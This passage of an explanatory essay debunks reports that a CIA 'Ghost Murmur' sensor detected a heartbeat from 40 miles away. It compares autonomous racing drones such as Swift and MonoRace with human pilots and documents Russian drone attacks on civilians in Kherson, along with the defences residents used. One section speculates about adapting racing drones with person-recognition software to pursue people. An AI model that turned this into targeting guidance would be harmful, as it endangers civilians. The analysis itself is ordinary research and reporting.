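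US officials described the search at a news conference on 6 April, and Senate Democrats published the transcript as *President Trump Holds a Press Conference at the White House* (2026). President Donald Trump said the officer had used a "beeper-type apparatus" to transmit his location, and that it had saved his life. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said US forces had made contact with the officer on the Saturday and could then see where he was and identify him.

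Trump also said that intelligence officials had noticed something moving on the mountain at night, from 40 miles away, and kept a camera on it for 45 minutes. By his account, it stayed still for so long that they began to think they were mistaken, until the officer stood up. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, gave less detail about the method. He credited human assets and "exquisite technologies", and said the officer had been "invisible to the enemy, but not to the CIA", as CNN's *Trump Holds News Conference on Iran War* (2026) also records. The CIA declined to answer questions about the technology, according to *‘I’d love to keep that a secret, Mr. President’* (Cooper, Toropin and Amiri, 2026).

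The next day, the New York Post cited unnamed sources who said a CIA device called Ghost Murmur had helped locate the officer by detecting a heartbeat. Ynet's *CIA's experimental ‘Ghost Murmur’ device reportedly helped locate downed pilot in Iran* summarised the claim that diamond sensors detected the magnetic field of the officer's heart and artificial intelligence software separated the heartbeat from the noise. The Post's sources named Skunk Works, the arms company Lockheed Martin's secret projects division, as the developer. Lockheed declined to comment. One source said the device worked best in remote places with few people and needed a lot of processing time.

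The strongest on-the-record support came from Trump, who told the Post that the tool had been "very important", according to *Donald Trump reveals secret CIA ‘Ghost Murmur’ tool was ‘very important’* (McDonald, 2026). In the quoted remarks, Trump did not say what the tool measured or from how far away. McDonald added that it was unclear whether the 40-mile figure referred to Ghost Murmur. In the transcript, Trump gave that figure when describing something that officials could see moving, then immediately talked about the camera. Later accounts of a heartbeat sensor working from 40 miles away thus appear to have attributed another instrument's range to Ghost Murmur.

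The official account also makes sense without a heartbeat sensor. Ynet identified the beeper as CSEL, a locator beacon that Boeing makes for aircrew, and reported that rescuers still lacked the officer's exact position until a late stage. A beacon that narrowed the search to one mountain and a camera that picked out a moving head would have been enough to find him. The officer wanted his own side to find him and carried a transmitter, much as Warwick carried a tag for the sensors in his laboratory. The Iranians had no access to the signal and failed to find an injured man on foot, although American deception and air strikes also hindered them.

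### A heartbeat at 64 kilometres

The electric currents that drive a heartbeat do produce a magnetic field, and doctors can use it to diagnose irregular rhythms. From a distance the heart behaves roughly like a small magnet with two poles, a dipole. The fields of the two poles almost cancel each other out from far away, so the total falls with the cube of the distance:

B(r) = B₀(r₀/r)³

B₀ is the field at a known distance r₀. In Scientific American's *Is the ‘Ghost Murmur’ quantum device possible?*, John Wikswo, a physicist at Vanderbilt University who has measured the heart's field since the 1970s, put the surface of the chest about 10 centimetres from the source. At 1 metre the field has dropped to a thousandth of its strength at the chest, and at 1 kilometre to a trillionth.

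A typical published value for the field's peak at the chest is 100 picotesla, about 500,000 times weaker than the Earth's field. Sixty-four kilometres is 640,000 times as far as 10 centimetres, and 640,000 cubed is about 2.6 × 10¹⁷. Dividing 100 picotesla by that number gives 3.8 × 10⁻²⁸ tesla.

The noise levels of two sensors show how small this is. *Magnetocardiography measurements using an optically pumped magnetometer under ambient conditions* (Patel, Kesavaraja C and colleagues, 2026) describes heartbeat recordings made at five places on the chest, outside a shielded room. With two sensors working as a pair, the noise was below 3 picotesla for a measurement of about one second. In 2010, Dang, Maloof and Romalis at Princeton described one of the most sensitive magnetometers on record. Its noise was about 0.16 femtotesla, nearly 20,000 times lower, but it worked only inside magnetic shielding.

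Averaging a signal for longer reduces random noise, but only by the square root of the time, so a signal 10 times weaker takes 100 times as long to find. The table gives the time each sensor would need for a heartbeat just to equal the noise.

| Distance | Peak field of the heart (tesla) | Sensor of Patel and colleagues | Princeton sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 10⁻¹⁰ | under 1 second | under 1 second |
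| 1 m | 10⁻¹³ | 15 minutes | under 1 second |
| 10 m | 10⁻¹⁶ | 29 years | 3 seconds |
| 100 m | 10⁻¹⁹ | 29 million years | 30 days |
| 1 km | 10⁻²² | 29 trillion years | 81,000 years |
| 64 km | 3.8 × 10⁻²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁴ years | 5.6 × 10¹⁵ years |

The last figure is about 400,000 times the age of the universe. Even this calculation favours Ghost Murmur, because it assumes that the heart beats perfectly regularly, the man keeps still and nothing else nearby produces a magnetic field.

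The Post's source pointed out that the Iranian desert was a very quiet place for such a measurement. The quiet would help, because power lines, transformers and railways would swamp a good magnetometer in a city, as the physicist Mark Limes explained in Physics World's *Portable sensor detects biomagnetic signals in noisy outdoor environments*. But the Earth's own field fluctuates everywhere, and Chad Orzel, a physicist at Union College in New York State, told Scientific American that the device would also have to contend with the hearts of sheep, dogs and jackrabbits. A heart's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so a heart 1 kilometre from the sensor would register 64 cubed, or about 260,000, times more strongly than an identical one at 64 kilometres. If a jackrabbit's heart produced a thousandth of a man's field, the jackrabbit's signal from 1 kilometre would still be about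 260 times stronger than the man's from 64.

The usual way to remove background noise is to subtract one sensor's reading from another's, which cancels whatever affects both equally. This works at the chest because the nearer sensor picks up much more of the heartbeat. At 64 kilometres, two sensors a metre apart would receive almost exactly the same heartbeat signal, so the subtraction would leave only about one part in 21,000 of it.

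A secret device might be better than any published one, but it would need to be hundreds of billions of times better than the Princeton sensor to detect the heartbeat in about a second. Greater sensitivity would also make it pick up the jackrabbits and the Earth more clearly. Bradley Roth, a physicist at Oakland University in Michigan, told Scientific American that even a version carried by helicopter would be a revolutionary advance.

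The claim is less absurd if the device flew close to the officer. McDonald reported that Thad Walker, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, guessed it might be a group of diamond sensors on a drone. Walker thought the best such sensors he knew of would still need days of averaging to detect a heart at 100 metres. That is optimistic by the cube law, since a single sensor as good as Princeton's would need a month. Anyone who could keep a drone 100 metres from the right spot for days could have found the man more easily with, for example, a thermal imager.

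The Military.com article *Ghost Murmur* calls the device "not disproven, but not substantiated". That is a fair description of the possibility that the CIA owns a magnetic sensor by that name, but too generous for the claim that it detected a heart from 40 miles away. In *Quantum's Quietest Branch*, a later assessment in the military affairs publication War on the Rocks, Chávez and Yao (2026) rejected the heartbeat story as almost certainly false but argued that armies should adopt similar magnetometers for other uses, such as finding submarines and mines, mapping underground areas and navigating without GPS. A submarine contains thousands of tonnes of steel, and even a rifle disturbs the magnetic field around it at close range. An unarmed person carries hardly any steel, so magnetic sensing is better suited to finding weapons than people.

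### What software cannot recover

The Post's source compared the task to hearing one voice in a stadium the size of a desert, with artificial intelligence picking out the voice. The comparison is misleading because the heart's magnetic field weakens much faster with distance than sound does. The pressure of a sound wave in open air is inversely proportional to distance, apart from absorption, so moving from 10 centimetres to 64 kilometres would weaken it 640,000 times. The same move would weaken the heart's magnetic field by the cube of that number.

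Software can help a great deal when a recording contains a usable signal. It can filter out the steady hum of a power line, combine many sensors, or search for the known shape of a heartbeat. What it cannot do is add information about the person to the recording. A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, states this limit:

I(X; f(Y)) ≤ I(X; Y)

X is whether the man is there, Y is the recording, and f(Y) is anything a program computes from the recording. I is the amount of information one thing gives about another. No program's output can give more information about whether the man is there than the recording does.

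Another result gives the amount available. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, showed in 1948 that a noisy signal can deliver at most

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

bits per second, where B is the range of frequencies in use and S/N is the power of the signal divided by that of the noise. For a heart at 64 kilometres and the Princeton sensor, the limit is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴ bits per second. Whether a man is there is a yes-or-no question, worth at most one bit, and one bit at this rate would take almost 4 million billion years.

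A neural network trained to recognize heartbeats might report one even if the data contained no detectable trace of a heart, but it would be as likely to do so for an empty mountain as for an occupied one. RF-Pose also filled gaps using what it had learned about bodies, but its radio echoes did vary with a person's posture.

A program could do better if it also had a beacon signal, a thermal image or a record of movement. *Ghost Murmur* suggests that the real system may have used movement, heat or the emissions of the man's equipment. In that case, the press would have credited the wrong sensor.

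### Reading a heartbeat with a laser

A laser can detect a heartbeat from much farther away than a magnetometer can. Each beat moves the skin slightly, and a laser vibrometer measures the Doppler shift of light reflected from the skin or clothing. The formula is the same as for radar, but the laser's wavelength is tens of thousands of times shorter. Skin moving at 1 millimetre per second shifts a 10-centimetre radar wave by 0.02 hertz, but it shifts infrared light of 1.5 micrometres by about 1,300 hertz.

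The beam also stays narrow, so most of its energy can reach a target hundreds of metres away. MIT Technology Review reported in 2019 that the Pentagon had such a device, Jetson, which could read a heartbeat from 200 metres. Its developers hoped to identify people by their heartbeat patterns, which differ from person to person, and claimed more than 95 per cent accuracy in good conditions. That would go further than the X-ray van, which can only detect someone's presence. To identify someone, though, the operator would need an earlier recording of that person's heartbeat.

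Anyone who knows about the laser can hide from it fairly easily. Jetson could work through a shirt or a light jacket but not a thick winter coat, and it needed about 30 seconds on someone sitting or standing still. A wall, a rock or a hedge would block the beam. The operator also has to know where to aim. A laser could not have reached the airman's chest while he lay hidden in his crevice, and the camera had already found him by the time he stood up.

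## Racing drones that react faster than human pilots

An X-ray van or a heartbeat laser may find someone but cannot go after them. Drone racing provides the best measurements of how well machines move compared with trained people, because both fly similar aircraft around the same course. In first-person-view racing, a pilot wears a headset showing live video from a small four-rotor drone and steers it through a series of gates, sometimes at more than 100 kilometres an hour. An autonomous drone must fly the course using its own sensors and computer.

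Autonomous racing drones were at first much slower than human pilots. At their first contest, in 2016, the top speed was 0.6 metres per second, about half walking pace (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, *MonoRace*, 2026). At a 2019 contest with a million-dollar prize, the professional pilot Gabriel Kocher flew the course in 6 seconds, according to the survey *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023). The two best autonomous drones took almost twice as long.

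### Swift

Three years later, a drone system called Swift beat champion pilots. Its developers, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Intel, explained how it worked in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023).

Swift used a camera and an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. Software estimated the drone's movement from both, but small errors accumulated, so the estimate drifted from the true position. To correct the drift, a neural network found the corners of the gates in the camera images, and Swift used a map of the course to work out its position from where the corners appeared.

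A second, much smaller network controlled the flight. It received 31 numbers describing the drone's position and motion, the next gate and the previous command. It used these to calculate how much thrust to apply and how fast to rotate, the same commands that human pilots give.

This second network learned by trial and error in a simulator. It earned rewards for approaching the next gate and keeping it in view, and a penalty for crashing. Training took 50 minutes on one workstation, the equivalent of a month in the air, according to the University of Zurich. A simulated drone does not behave exactly like a real one, so the researchers flew the real drone for about 50 seconds while cameras around the track, which Swift did not use when racing, recorded its true position. They measured the errors in the sensors and the simulator, added them to the simulation and trained the network again.

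The races took place in June 2022 in an aircraft hangar near Zurich. Each lap was 75 metres long and had seven gates, and the first drone to complete three laps won. The human pilots had a week to practise, and their drones carried ballast to match the weight of Swift's computer and camera. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, the 2019 Drone Racing League world champion, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta, who had twice won an international cup, and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, three times Swiss champion.

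Swift won 15 of its 25 races against human pilots, which is impressive but not overwhelming. If Swift and the pilots had been evenly matched, it would still have won at least 15 about 21 per cent of the time. Four of its ten losses followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and two were due to slower flying.

The lap times are better evidence that Swift was faster. Its best race was half a second quicker than any pilot's. Gizmodo reported the time of 17.47 seconds as a single lap, but it must be for all three, since each lap took about 5 seconds. *On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025) calculates from the published recordings that the best single laps were 5.11 seconds for Swift and 5.19 for a human. It also reports that the human reached a higher top speed, 21.5 metres per second against 19.4. Swift was faster because it took tighter turns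 and a shorter route.

### What 180 milliseconds are worth

Kaufmann and colleagues put the delay between sensing and acting at 40 milliseconds for Swift and an average of 220 for expert pilots. The distance a drone travels during that delay is

d = vt

where v is its speed and t is the delay. At 20 metres per second, roughly Swift's top speed, the drone travels 0.8 metres before Swift responds and 4.4 metres before a pilot does. At the 28 metres per second that a later drone reached, the distances are 1.1 and 6.2 metres.

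Swift reacted more than five times faster than the human pilots but won its best race by less than 3 per cent. Fast reactions matter most when something unexpected happens, but the gates do not move, and a pilot who has practised for a week knows where to turn before reaching them. The clearest benefit of Swift's faster reactions in Zurich was at the start, where it took off 120 milliseconds before the pilots on average. The pilots also had an advantage, because their cameras took 120 pictures a second and Swift's took 30.

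Swift's faster reactions hardly matter to a person on foot, because even a human pilot reacts before the person can move their whole body out of the way. Someone who dodges a drone by jumping sideways with an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared moves ½ × 5 × t² metres in t seconds. That is 4 millimetres in the time Swift takes to react and 12 centimetres in the time a pilot takes. Swift's drone could also produce thrust of about four times its own weight, enough to accelerate sideways nearly eight times as hard as the person.

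This calculation concerns only what the aircraft could do. Swift had no software for recognising people, and nobody tested it against a pedestrian. The calculation suggests that the person's main problem is the drone's speed and agility, which a skilled human pilot can also use. Someone who notices the drone 30 metres away, approaching at 20 metres per second, has a second and a half before it arrives, which might be enough to get through a door right next to them.

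### Abu Dhabi, 2025 and 2026

Swift's developers organised their own races and could record data on the track in advance. The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League set a harder test in April 2025. It supplied the drones, chose the course and banned external tracking. Each drone had one forward-facing camera and an inertial sensor, and had to fly two laps through 11 gates with openings 1.5 metres wide.

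A team from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands won with MonoRace (Bahnam et al.). Its fastest run took 16.56 seconds, and it reached 28.23 metres per second. It also beat three world champion pilots in a knockout tournament. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) called this the first time an autonomous drone had beaten human champions in an international competition.

The knockout results are weaker evidence about speed than the headlines suggested. MonoRace finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59, but its opponents have no recorded times in those races, and neither side has one in the final. The best human time listed for any heat of the tournament was 19.71 seconds, so MonoRace was clearly faster over a clean run, but the pilots it met never completed a clean run against it. The other autonomous teams did worse, and two of them lost to humans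 in the quarter-finals.

Speed also made MonoRace less reliable. The team trained several control networks, and the most dependable, which was also among the slowest, completed about 88 per cent of 43 flights. The network that won the separate time trial completed five of seven flights. Both crashes happened because the drone turned so violently that its acceleration exceeded its sensor's limit of 16 g, or 16 times the acceleration due to gravity. The team fixed this by having the software use a calculated acceleration whenever the sensor reached its limit.

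A human pilot won the next contest, in January 2026. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, had the fastest autonomous drone, with a best time of 12.032 seconds against 12.832 for the Delft team, according to Business Wire's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). The institute's drone then raced the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim in a best-of-nine final and lost 5–4. Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* reported that Kim often let the autonomous drone lead in the early heats and flew carefully until it crashed. In the deciding heat, the autonomous drone clipped a gate and could not recover.

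Kim's tactic worked because he could see his opponent and adjust how much risk he took. Swift had the same weakness as the drone Kim beat. It had no information about its opponent, so it flew as fast as it could whether it was far ahead or far behind.

*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes later races between several autonomous drones and a human pilot. Each autonomous drone waited a random 50 to 250 milliseconds after the signal, which removed its advantage at the start. This makes it easier to attribute a win to better flying, though the drones' reactions in the air were not delayed. The pilot had two hours to practise for the recorded races and knew the layout from earlier experiments.

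### Robots in other sports

Humanoid robots improved even faster at running. In April 2025, Beijing held a half-marathon for robots and people, in which 21 robots started and six finished. The winning robot, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours 40 minutes, fell once and needed three battery changes. It followed a signal from a device worn by a person running ahead, while handlers steered many of the other robots by remote control.

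A year later, a robot made by the Chinese phone company Honor won in 50 minutes 26 seconds, about seven minutes faster than the human world record. It navigated the course itself. A remotely operated Honor robot finished two minutes earlier, but the rules added 20 per cent to the times of such robots. An unarmed person could therefore no longer count on outrunning a humanoid robot on a good road.

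Table tennis tests reactions better than drone racing does, because the opponent tries to be unpredictable. In April 2026 Sony AI reported in *Nature* that Ace, an autonomous robot arm, had won three of five matches against elite players and lost both of its matches against professionals. Ace relied on cameras around the court, which gave it a view of the ball that no human player has, and it could not have pursued a person outside the room.

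Human operators directed the humanoid robots that fought in kickboxing matches in Hangzhou in May 2025. The matches showed that the robots had balance and sturdy joints, but not that they could decide how to fight. Motor racing with self-driving cars is a more useful comparison. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports that the best autonomous car in Abu Dhabi was 10 seconds slower than the professional driver Daniil Kvyat in 2024, and that lap times improved drastically in the second season.

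### From sport to force

Bunker and Bunker (2026), in *AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack*, called MonoRace's victory an overlooked "AlphaGo moment" with implications for future war. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016. Bahnam and colleagues acknowledged that such fast flight immediately suggests offensive and defensive military uses, although they hoped most uses would be civilian.

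The comparison with AlphaGo is helpful only up to a point, because a program that can beat every human player has mastered all of Go, while racing is only one part of a pursuit. In the dark office building, a racing drone would be very good at reaching the person if the route were open, but its racing skill would not help with the other four steps.

The racing systems also depended on knowing the course. Bahnam and colleagues describe a flight plan with the positions of the gates, which MonoRace's software compared with the camera images, although Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reported that the drone flew without a preloaded map. The vision system detected rectangular gates but not other drones. In a race with four autonomous drones, MonoRace caught up with a slower one and flew into it, and it would presumably have hit a person in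 its path the same way, by accident.

This objection is weaker than it was in 2022. Preparing a drone for a new place used to require precise tracking equipment, but MonoRace needed none. Bosello and colleagues adapted their gate detector to a new arena starting from only 80 hand-labelled images. An attacker could replace the gate detector with software that recognises people, which is already common. Flying through an unmapped building at 28 metres per second would be much harder, because the drone would have to discover the walls and doorways as it went, but it could fly far more slowly and still catch someone on foot.

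Changed conditions are a more persistent problem. Swift could fail if the lighting changed how the track looked, and in January 2026 Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, told Khaleej Times that unfamiliar lighting and turbulence from nearby drones could still make her team's drone lose control. Only one of the four drones finished that event's first group race. About 3,000 teams entered the online qualifying rounds of another autonomous contest, the AI Grand Prix (Troha, 2026, *Woodruff School Team Ranks Among Top 10 of AI Drone Competition*). Its organisers planned to hold the races indoors with consistent lighting. A person in hiding could switch off the lights or hang up a blanket, but nobody in these races was allowed to do such things.

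However, a crash matters less to an attacker than to a racing team, because the attacker would lose only a cheap drone and could send another. The person targeted might not survive the first drone that hits them.

Short battery life limits drones in a similar way. Racing drones usually fly for only a few minutes, which I-Connect007's *New Algorithm Flies Drones Faster Than Human Racing Pilots* gives as a reason they need to finish their tasks quickly. At 20 metres per second, a drone can cover 3.6 kilometres in three minutes, which is ample for chasing someone nearby, but three minutes is far too short for guarding them afterwards unless someone keeps sending fresh drones.

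A closed door would stop a racing drone, because it has no hand to turn the handle. Robots with arms can open doors, but handling unfamiliar objects has been harder for them than running along a road. Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, reported in April 2025 that its two-armed robot could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The company acknowledged that the robot often made mistakes, even though nobody in those homes was trying to stop it.

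An armed force can avoid many of these problems by leaving the hardest decisions to a person. Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026) describes a military drone from Neros, a company founded by drone racers, that flies itself to a target after an operator selects the target.

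## Drone attacks on civilians in Kherson

Since the summer of 2024, Russian soldiers have used small, remotely operated drones to find, follow and bomb civilians in and around Kherson, a city in southern Ukraine. Russia captured Kherson early in its 2022 invasion. Its troops withdrew across the Dnipro River that November, and the river has been the front line there since. The drone operators work from the left bank and attack people on the right bank.

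Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old mother of two, was cycling to an appointment in September 2024 when a drone took off from a roof. According to Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025), the drone followed her for nearly 300 metres and dropped a munition that exploded nearby, injuring her neck, a leg and a rib. A Telegram channel linked to the Russian military posted the drone's video. Human Rights Watch reported that the channel described her in the caption as a Ukrainian soldier on a bicycle and said the drone had eliminated her.

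Most of the drones in the early attacks were commercial camera quadcopters, modified to drop an explosive and fly back. Others explode on impact, and residents reported more of these in 2025. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Deadly Drones* (2025) gives such drones a range of about 30 kilometres and a battery life of around an hour. They can exceed 100 kilometres an hour, roughly the top speed of the drone that won a race in Abu Dhabi in 2025.

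### What the investigators found

The most detailed evidence comes from *They are hunting us* (May 2025), a report by the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine. The UN Human Rights Council set up the three-member commission in March 2022. Its investigators interviewed 91 people from the affected area, including victims, officials, doctors and aid workers. They also examined more than 300 videos of attacks and matched 124 of them to particular places. In some cases they found and interviewed the person in the video, which let them check the attackers' recording against the victim's account. The videos are a biased sample, however, because the channels that posted them were celebrating successful attacks and had little reason to show an operator who missed or decided to leave someone alone.

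The UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine published a second report, *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine*, in October 2025. Investigators interviewed another 226 people, though not all of them about drones, and located 247 videos. The first report had described attacks along 100 kilometres of the river, and the second extended this to more than 300 kilometres across three regions. Local authorities in those regions counted over 200 civilians killed and over 2,000 injured by short-range drones since July 2024.

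Human Rights Watch separately analysed 83 videos and documented at least 45 deliberate attacks between June and December 2024. Its findings support the Commission's account, although both investigations relied partly on videos from Russian Telegram channels.

The UN monitors, who are separate from the Commission, verify each casualty individually. In *Deadly Drones*, they attributed 395 deaths and 2,635 injuries across Ukraine between February 2022 and April 2025 to short-range drones. Of these, 179 deaths and 1,481 injuries occurred in government-held parts of the Kherson region.

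The monthly numbers rose sharply in 2026. The table gives the monitors' figures for short-range drones throughout Ukraine. The June figures come from *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), a monthly update from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), and the February figures come from an earlier issue. The September figures come from UA.News' *Russian shelling claimed the lives of 328 people in September* (2026), and the October figures from *Кървав октомври 2026 г* (2026), an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

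| Month of 2026 | Killed | Injured | Share of all civilian casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 52 | 222 | 29% |
| June | 89 | 588 | 30% |
| September | 87 | 475 | 23% |
| October | 68 | 380 | 19% |

June's total was the highest of the war until then. The share fell afterwards partly because other weapons killed and injured more people. Missiles and long-range drones, which cannot see individual people, caused 55 per cent of October's civilian casualties, mostly by hitting buildings. All weapons together killed at least 372 civilians that month, bringing the verified total since 2022 to 17,994, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *At least 372 civilians killed in Russian attacks on Ukraine in Oct* (2026).

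In May 2025 the Commission concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity and the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians. It treated the publication of the videos as a further war crime, an outrage upon personal dignity, and found that the main purpose of the attacks was to spread terror. It also said that Russian forces may have committed the crime of forcible transfer, which means driving people from their homes. By October, with evidence from a longer stretch of the river, it had concluded that they had committed this crime.

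Investigators made these findings, and no court has tested them. Neither report cites a written order to attack civilians. The Commission inferred that the attacks followed a policy because several units under one command used the same methods for more than a year, and apparently nobody in authority stopped them. A Telegram channel with 50,000 followers, officially registered in Russia, posted videos of the attacks almost daily. Such channels declared much of Kherson a "red zone" in which any vehicle or movement would be a target.

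Thousands of people left. A woman from Antonivka, a settlement beside the city, told the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine that drone numbers had risen from a few a day to between three and five an hour. Some places emptied almost completely, and most of those who stayed were old, could hardly walk or were looking after someone who couldn't leave. Artillery hit many of the same towns, so drones were not the only reason people left. But residents who had put up with everything else told the investigators they left when drones destroyed their homes.

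Russia does not recognise the Commission. It had left 35 of its written requests unanswered by October 2025 and 41 by September 2026, as Pitsuriak and Kovalenko (2026) reported for the Ukrainian news site Babel. Russian authorities have accused Ukraine of similar attacks on civilians on the left bank. The Commission reached no conclusion on the accusation because it could not enter that area and the former residents it interviewed had not seen such attacks. The monitors found that 89 per cent of the drone casualties they verified up to April 2025 came from Russian attacks on government-held territory. That figure may overstate the difference between the two sides, because the monitors have little access to Russian-held areas.

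### What the operators could see

A daylight camera on a small drone gives its operator a detailed view from above. The width of ground it covers is

w = 2h tan(θ/2)

where h is the drone's height and θ is the angle of view. From 100 metres up, a camera with a 70-degree view covers a strip 140 metres wide. If the picture is 4,000 pixels across, each pixel covers 3.5 centimetres and a person's shoulders span about 14 pixels. A lens that magnifies seven times would raise that to nearly 100, enough to show clothing, a bicycle or a shopping bag. The live video may be coarser than this, but the Commission reviewed hundreds of recordings and found that the operators had a good view of their targets. Most of the attacks in its first paper took place in daylight.

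The drone's main advantage in Kherson was its position. It gave a soldier several kilometres away, across a river, a view of the street from directly overhead. A daylight camera detects almost nothing that a human eye would miss from the same spot, so Warwick's premise that machines sense more than people explains little of what happened there.

Some short-range drones also carry thermal imagers, which do detect something people cannot see. Every object gives off infrared radiation, and the power that leaves each square metre of its surface is

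M = εσT⁴

Here T is the temperature in kelvins and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity, ε, measures how well the surface radiates, from 0 to 1. Skin, cloth, soil and concrete are all fairly close to 1. On a night when the ground is at 15°C, it radiates about 390 watts per square metre, compared with about 497 for bare skin at 33°C and 418 for the outside of a coat at 20°C. The imager displays these differences as lighter and darker areas. A good one can detect a difference of a twentieth of a degree, so even the coat stands out clearly.

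Thermal imaging fails when the background is as warm as the person. On a summer afternoon, paving can warm to skin temperature, so a person standing on it fades from the image, then reappears as a cool shape as the paving gets hotter. Walls and ordinary window glass block the radiation, thick fog and heavy rain weaken it, and leaves can hide parts of the body. A warm engine or a dog can cause a false alarm.

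Thermal images are usually coarser than daylight ones. From a height of 100 metres, an imager with a 40-degree view and 640 pixels across covers about 11 centimetres per pixel, so a person's shoulders span four or five pixels. The operator can see that something warm is moving, but probably not whether it is a soldier or a pensioner. Residents told the Commission in 2025 that drones had begun to fly at night and in bad weather. The Commission did not report how many of the attacks used thermal imagers, so its reports cannot be used to work out how much the imagers added to the casualties.

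### Who chose the targets

All the drones the Commission documented in Kherson sent live video to a human operator, who chose whom to attack. Some operators waited for a car to stop and its passengers to open the doors before dropping the explosive.

In October 2024 a 68-year-old man near Antonivka noticed a drone following his car and got out. He told the UN monitors that he pulled at his grey hair to show his age, then raised his hands to show he was unarmed. The operator dropped a shell on him and injured him. A human opponent can in principle feel pity, but this man could not speak to the operator or tell whether the operator was hesitating. A wounded man in the Kharkiv region had more success by pretending to be dead so that the drone hovering above him would not drop a second munition.

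The operators may sometimes have mistaken civilians for soldiers. *Deadly Drones* is more cautious than the Commission about their intentions, and concludes that in many cases they failed to check whom they were attacking. About two thirds of the casualties from drones were men, compared with 50 to 55 per cent for other weapons in the Kherson region. The monitors thought operators might have assumed that men were soldiers. Men may also have spent more time outdoors, where drones are most dangerous. Neither explanation accounts for attacks on ambulances with visible emblems, and the monitors recorded at least 29 attacks on ambulances and emergency crews. The operators either ignored what they saw or did not look carefully enough, so better cameras would not have protected these people.

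Individual drones were also less effective than the videos suggest. In August 2024 the regional governor, Oleksandr Prokudin, reported about 3,300 drone attacks in thirty days that had killed seven people and injured 112, or roughly one casualty for every 28 attacks. The operators presumably aimed many of these drones at soldiers, equipment or buildings, so this isn't a hit rate. Still, it suggests that people in Kherson were in danger mainly because there were so many attacks, and only partly because any one drone was hard to escape.

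The number of attacks is limited because each drone needs a person to watch the video and steer. Software that chose which people to attack would remove much of that limit, which is one concern behind proposals for new law on autonomous weapons.

### Hiding from drones

Residents' first defence was to stay out of sight. The Commission found that they stayed indoors as much as possible, waited for cloudy days to go out and walked under trees. These precautions did not always work. In January 2025, a woman walking her dog tried to hide under a bush from two drones, which dropped explosives on either side of her. The same month, a man hid under a tree and a drone stopped above it. He jumped aside just before the explosion but still suffered five serious leg injuries. Cloud and darkness hide people from a daylight camera at a distance, but a drone can fly below the cloud, and a thermal imager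 works in the dark.

People also hid signs that their homes were occupied. One woman stopped hanging her laundry outside, and another resident said that a generator left in the middle of a yard would certainly be hit. These precautions suggest that drone operators watched the area closely. They also made daily life harder, with no guarantee that they worked.

Hearing was residents' most useful means of detecting drones. One man heard a drone in August 2024 and got inside in time, but his neighbour did not and died of his injuries. The explosion also injured an older woman who had difficulty walking and was sitting in the same yard. If a drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour and becomes audible at 200 metres, it arrives about seven seconds later. A fit person near a doorway can get inside in that time, but many of the people who remained in Kherson could not, and others heard nothing until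 the drone was overhead.

Walls hide people from both kinds of camera and can stop some of the fragments from a small explosive. But drones also struck roofs, windows and balconies, and often set the buildings on fire. One woman fled into her garage to escape a drone, which then hit the garage roof and injured her. A solid underground shelter is much safer, but people have to leave it for food, water and medicine.

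Evacuation was probably the most effective protection. Children made up less than 2 per cent of the drone casualties up to April 2025, and *Deadly Drones* attributes this partly to orders that required families with children to leave frontline areas. But if the attackers aimed to empty the city, as the Commission concluded, evacuation also furthered that aim.

### Nets, detectors and jamming

Nets now cover some of the roads around Kherson. A photograph in Farrell's *'Life simply returned'* (2026), an article in the Kyiv Independent, shows one at the entrance to the city. A net can tangle a drone's rotors or make it explode a few metres above a car, where it does less damage. Nets work best against drones that have to hit their target, because a dropped munition may tear the net. A drone can also fly in through a gap or an open end. Storms damage nets too, and drones can attack the crews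 who repair them. The Commission's reports do not include a count of the attacks that nets prevented. A fair estimate would have to compare covered and uncovered roads with similar traffic and a similar number of drones.

A drone detector is a radio receiver that picks up the signals between a drone and its operator. It can warn people before they hear the drone, and because it transmits nothing, it does not reveal the person carrying it. But the warning does little for someone in an open field. Where several drones pass every hour, the alarm may sound so often that people have to ignore it or stay at home.

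A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies the drone uses, so the drone's receiver cannot make out the operator's commands. The jammer is usually closer to the drone than the operator is, which gives it an advantage because the power of a radio signal in open air falls with the square of the distance. If a jammer is 100 metres from the drone and an operator with an equally powerful transmitter is 10 kilometres away, the noise reaches the drone 100², or 10,000, times more strongly than the commands. A jammer only works on the frequencies it covers, so operators can respond by using others. It can also disrupt its owner's radios and reveal its position.

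Some drones trail a thin glass optical fibre instead of using radio. The fibre carries video to the operator and commands to the drone as pulses of light, so there is no radio signal to jam or detect. The fibre adds weight and can snag or break, and the drone still makes noise and can fly into a net.

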